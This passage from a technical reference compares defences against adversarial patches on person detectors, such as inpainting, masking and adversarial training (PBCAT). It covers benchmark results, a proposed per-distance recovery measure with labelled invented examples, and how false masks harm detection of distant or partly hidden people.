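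Filling in replaces the patch with a guess at what it hides. Jedi extends the surrounding pixels inwards, and DIFFender generates new content with a diffusion model. If the patch is on someone's chest, the guess may be a plausible piece of shirt, and detection could rise above the neutral-patch rate. But if the patch hides most of a distant person, the surrounding pixels are mainly road, and filling in with more road would remove the person from the image. In the benchmark, filling in helped some defences and not others.

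Adversarial training changes the detector itself by including attacked images in its training. *PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) places a patch at a random position inside about half of the training boxes. It divides each patch into 64 squares and keeps the half to which the detector's error is most sensitive. It also adds a faint disturbance to the whole image so that the detector learns to resist patterns larger than a small patch.

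The table gives AP in per cent for Faster R-CNN. AdvTexture and AdvCaT are clothing patterns, tested on computer-rendered people. AdvOD, from *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors* (2023), is adversarial training with only the faint disturbance.

| Test | No defence | Jedi | AdvOD | PBCAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INRIA, no patch | 96.2 | 92.3 | 95.9 | 95.4 |
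| INRIA, AdvPatch | 37.3 | 64.4 | 56.1 | 77.6 |
| Rendered, no pattern | 86.4 | 88.1 | 92.5 | 92.5 |
| Rendered, AdvTexture | 0.2 | 2.3 | 30.5 | 60.2 |
| Rendered, AdvCaT | 0.3 | 0.7 | 39.6 | 56.4 |

These attacks were adaptive: Li and colleagues made each pattern with full knowledge of the defence. Whether an attack is adaptive matters as much as distance when comparing studies. LGS reached an average AP of 81% on Faster R-CNN in the main tests of Zheng and colleagues' benchmark, which used patches made without regard to any defence. Against an adaptive AdvPatch, it reached 24%, which is lower than the detector's AP with no defence.

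The physical evidence for PBCAT is limited. Li and colleagues tested it on four indoor and outdoor videos supplied by the researchers who designed the two clothing attacks. The ordinary detector often missed the people wearing the clothing, while the PBCAT detector found them in "most frames". The paper gives no detection rates or distances.

A defence can perform worse in physical tests than in digital ones, as PAD did. This counts against Li and colleagues' argument that digital tests are sufficient because printing and real lighting weaken an attack. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, Jedi had the highest AP of the nine defences against the combined clothing pattern in rendered images, but only the fifth highest on the real clothes. PBCAT doesn't mask anything, so it can't fail the way PAD did, but its performance on distant people hasn't been measured. It also hasn't been shown to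 work on YOLO, the family of detectors used in most patch tests. According to the appendix to *PBCAT*, the method needs a network already adversarially trained on a large image collection, and none was available for YOLO.

### Recovery within one distance bin

A fairer score compares what a defence restores with what the pattern took away, at a single distance. The following measure is this reference's own arithmetic and not a published standard:

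recovery = (defended rate − attacked rate) / (neutral-patch rate − attacked rate)

The attacked rate is the detection rate with the adversarial patch. Both this rate and the neutral-patch rate are measured without a defence. The denominator is the pattern effect. A recovery of 0% means the defence left the detection rate unchanged, and 100% means it raised the rate to the neutral-patch rate. Filling in and adversarial training can exceed 100% if they also restore some detections lost because the patch covers part of the object. A negative value means the defence lowered the detection rate.

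Suppose two defences have these invented detection rates:

| Distance | Neutral patch | Attacked | Defence A | Defence B | Recovery, A | Recovery, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 96% | 60% | 78% | 69% | 50% | 25% |
| 9 m | 93% | 85% | 89% | 87% | 50% | 25% |

If defence A is tested only at 3 m and defence B only at 9 m, their detection rates will be 78% and 87%, and B will seem better by 9 points. But when both are tested at the same distance, whether 3 m or 9 m, A has the higher detection rate and recovers twice as much as B.

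The rendered tests by Zhang and colleagues come close to providing the necessary figures, though they use AP instead of detection rates and a random clothing texture as the neutral pattern. Against a pattern made for the undefended Faster R-CNN, adversarial training recovered 71% of the lost AP and Jedi recovered 6%. Against the combined pattern, which the researchers had trained on several defended detectors, adversarial training recovered 12% and Jedi 19%. Recovery therefore depends on the attack as well as the defence, so both defences have to be tested against the same patch.

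The measure is unreliable when the pattern effect is close to zero, as it often is at long range. Suppose the neutral-patch rate at 40 m is 32% and the attacked rate is 30%. A defended rate of 33% gives a recovery of 150%, and a defended rate of 29% gives −50%. The two defended rates differ by only 4 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

Recovery becomes imprecise well before its denominator reaches zero. If each rate in the table came from 100 independent frames, defence A's recovery would have a 95% margin of error of about ±27 percentage points at 3 m and ±94 at 9 m. Running the same footage with and without the defence reduces the margin, but the near bin will still give a far more precise estimate.

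If the adversarial patch hides the target less well than the neutral one, as happened with one of the vase patches, the denominator is negative and the recovery figure is meaningless. With detection rates of 30% (neutral), 33% (attacked) and 31% (defended), recovery comes out at 67%, even though the defence lowered the detection rate by two points. The measure is usable only in bins where the pattern effect is clearly above zero. In the other bins, the three rates are more informative than their ratio.

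### False masks on people nobody is attacking

Recovery counts only patched targets, so it doesn't show how much a defence worsens detection of unpatched ones. In the benchmark, LGS and DIFFender each lowered AP on clean photographs by about 6 points, Jedi by 5 and NutNet by 3. *I Don't Know You, But I Can Catch You* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), which introduced NutNet, had reported a loss of only 0.4% on its own selection of detectors and photographs.

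Small losses in detecting people without patches matter because most people aren't wearing one. Suppose a defence raises the detection rate from 30% to 75% for people with a patch and lowers it from 93% to 90% for everyone else. It loses more detections than it gains if fewer than one person in 16 wears a patch. An operator might accept that to catch a deliberate intruder, but in a car that has to detect pedestrians, the defence could do more harm than good.

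Testing a defence on ordinary clean photographs can fail to reveal that it masks people. PAD lost only 1.3 points on clean images, yet it masked people in the physical test. SAC lost nothing on clean images, but when Zhang and colleagues dressed rendered people in a random, unoptimised texture, AP was 88.5% for the undefended Faster R-CNN and 48.5% with SAC. SAC had presumably mistaken much of the clothing for a patch. Defences should therefore also be tested on neutral patches and boldly patterned clothing.

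False masks probably harm detection more when the person is farther away. With the camera from the earlier examples, a false mask of 20 × 20 pixels hides 3% of the box of a person 10 m away, but could hide 47% at 40 m.

NutNet also has difficulty with scale. It divides the image into blocks and checks each one separately, and Lin and colleagues chose the block size from the sizes of patches in earlier physical attacks. Suppose the blocks are 32 pixels wide and the software has shrunk the frame to 640 pixels. The 0.3 m patch on a person 10 m away is then 10 pixels wide and fills about a tenth of the block's area, which makes it harder to detect. If NutNet did detect the patch and masked the whole block, the mask could cover more than half of the person.

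Adversarial training doesn't mask any of the image, but it can also reduce detection of small targets. *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors* reports AP on clean COCO images by object size, averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. For Faster R-CNN, adversarial training lowered AP from 52.6% to 40.7% for large objects and from 24.3% to 15.0% for small ones. The loss in points is slightly smaller for small objects, but it is 38% of their original AP, compared with 23% for large ones. Li and colleagues acknowledge that PBCAT, which builds on the same training recipe, slightly reduces clean accuracy, but they don't break the loss down by object size.

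Partly hidden people are at risk for a different reason. Jedi masks areas with irregular detail, and Lin and colleagues note that complex backgrounds can mislead it. A hedge has a lot of irregular detail, so this kind of defence could mask both the hedge and the parts of a person visible through it. Even a small false mask may make the detector miss someone who is already half hidden, because detection falls faster once about half of the body is covered. The clean results of Zheng and colleagues are averages over whole photographs, so they can't show how often this happens.
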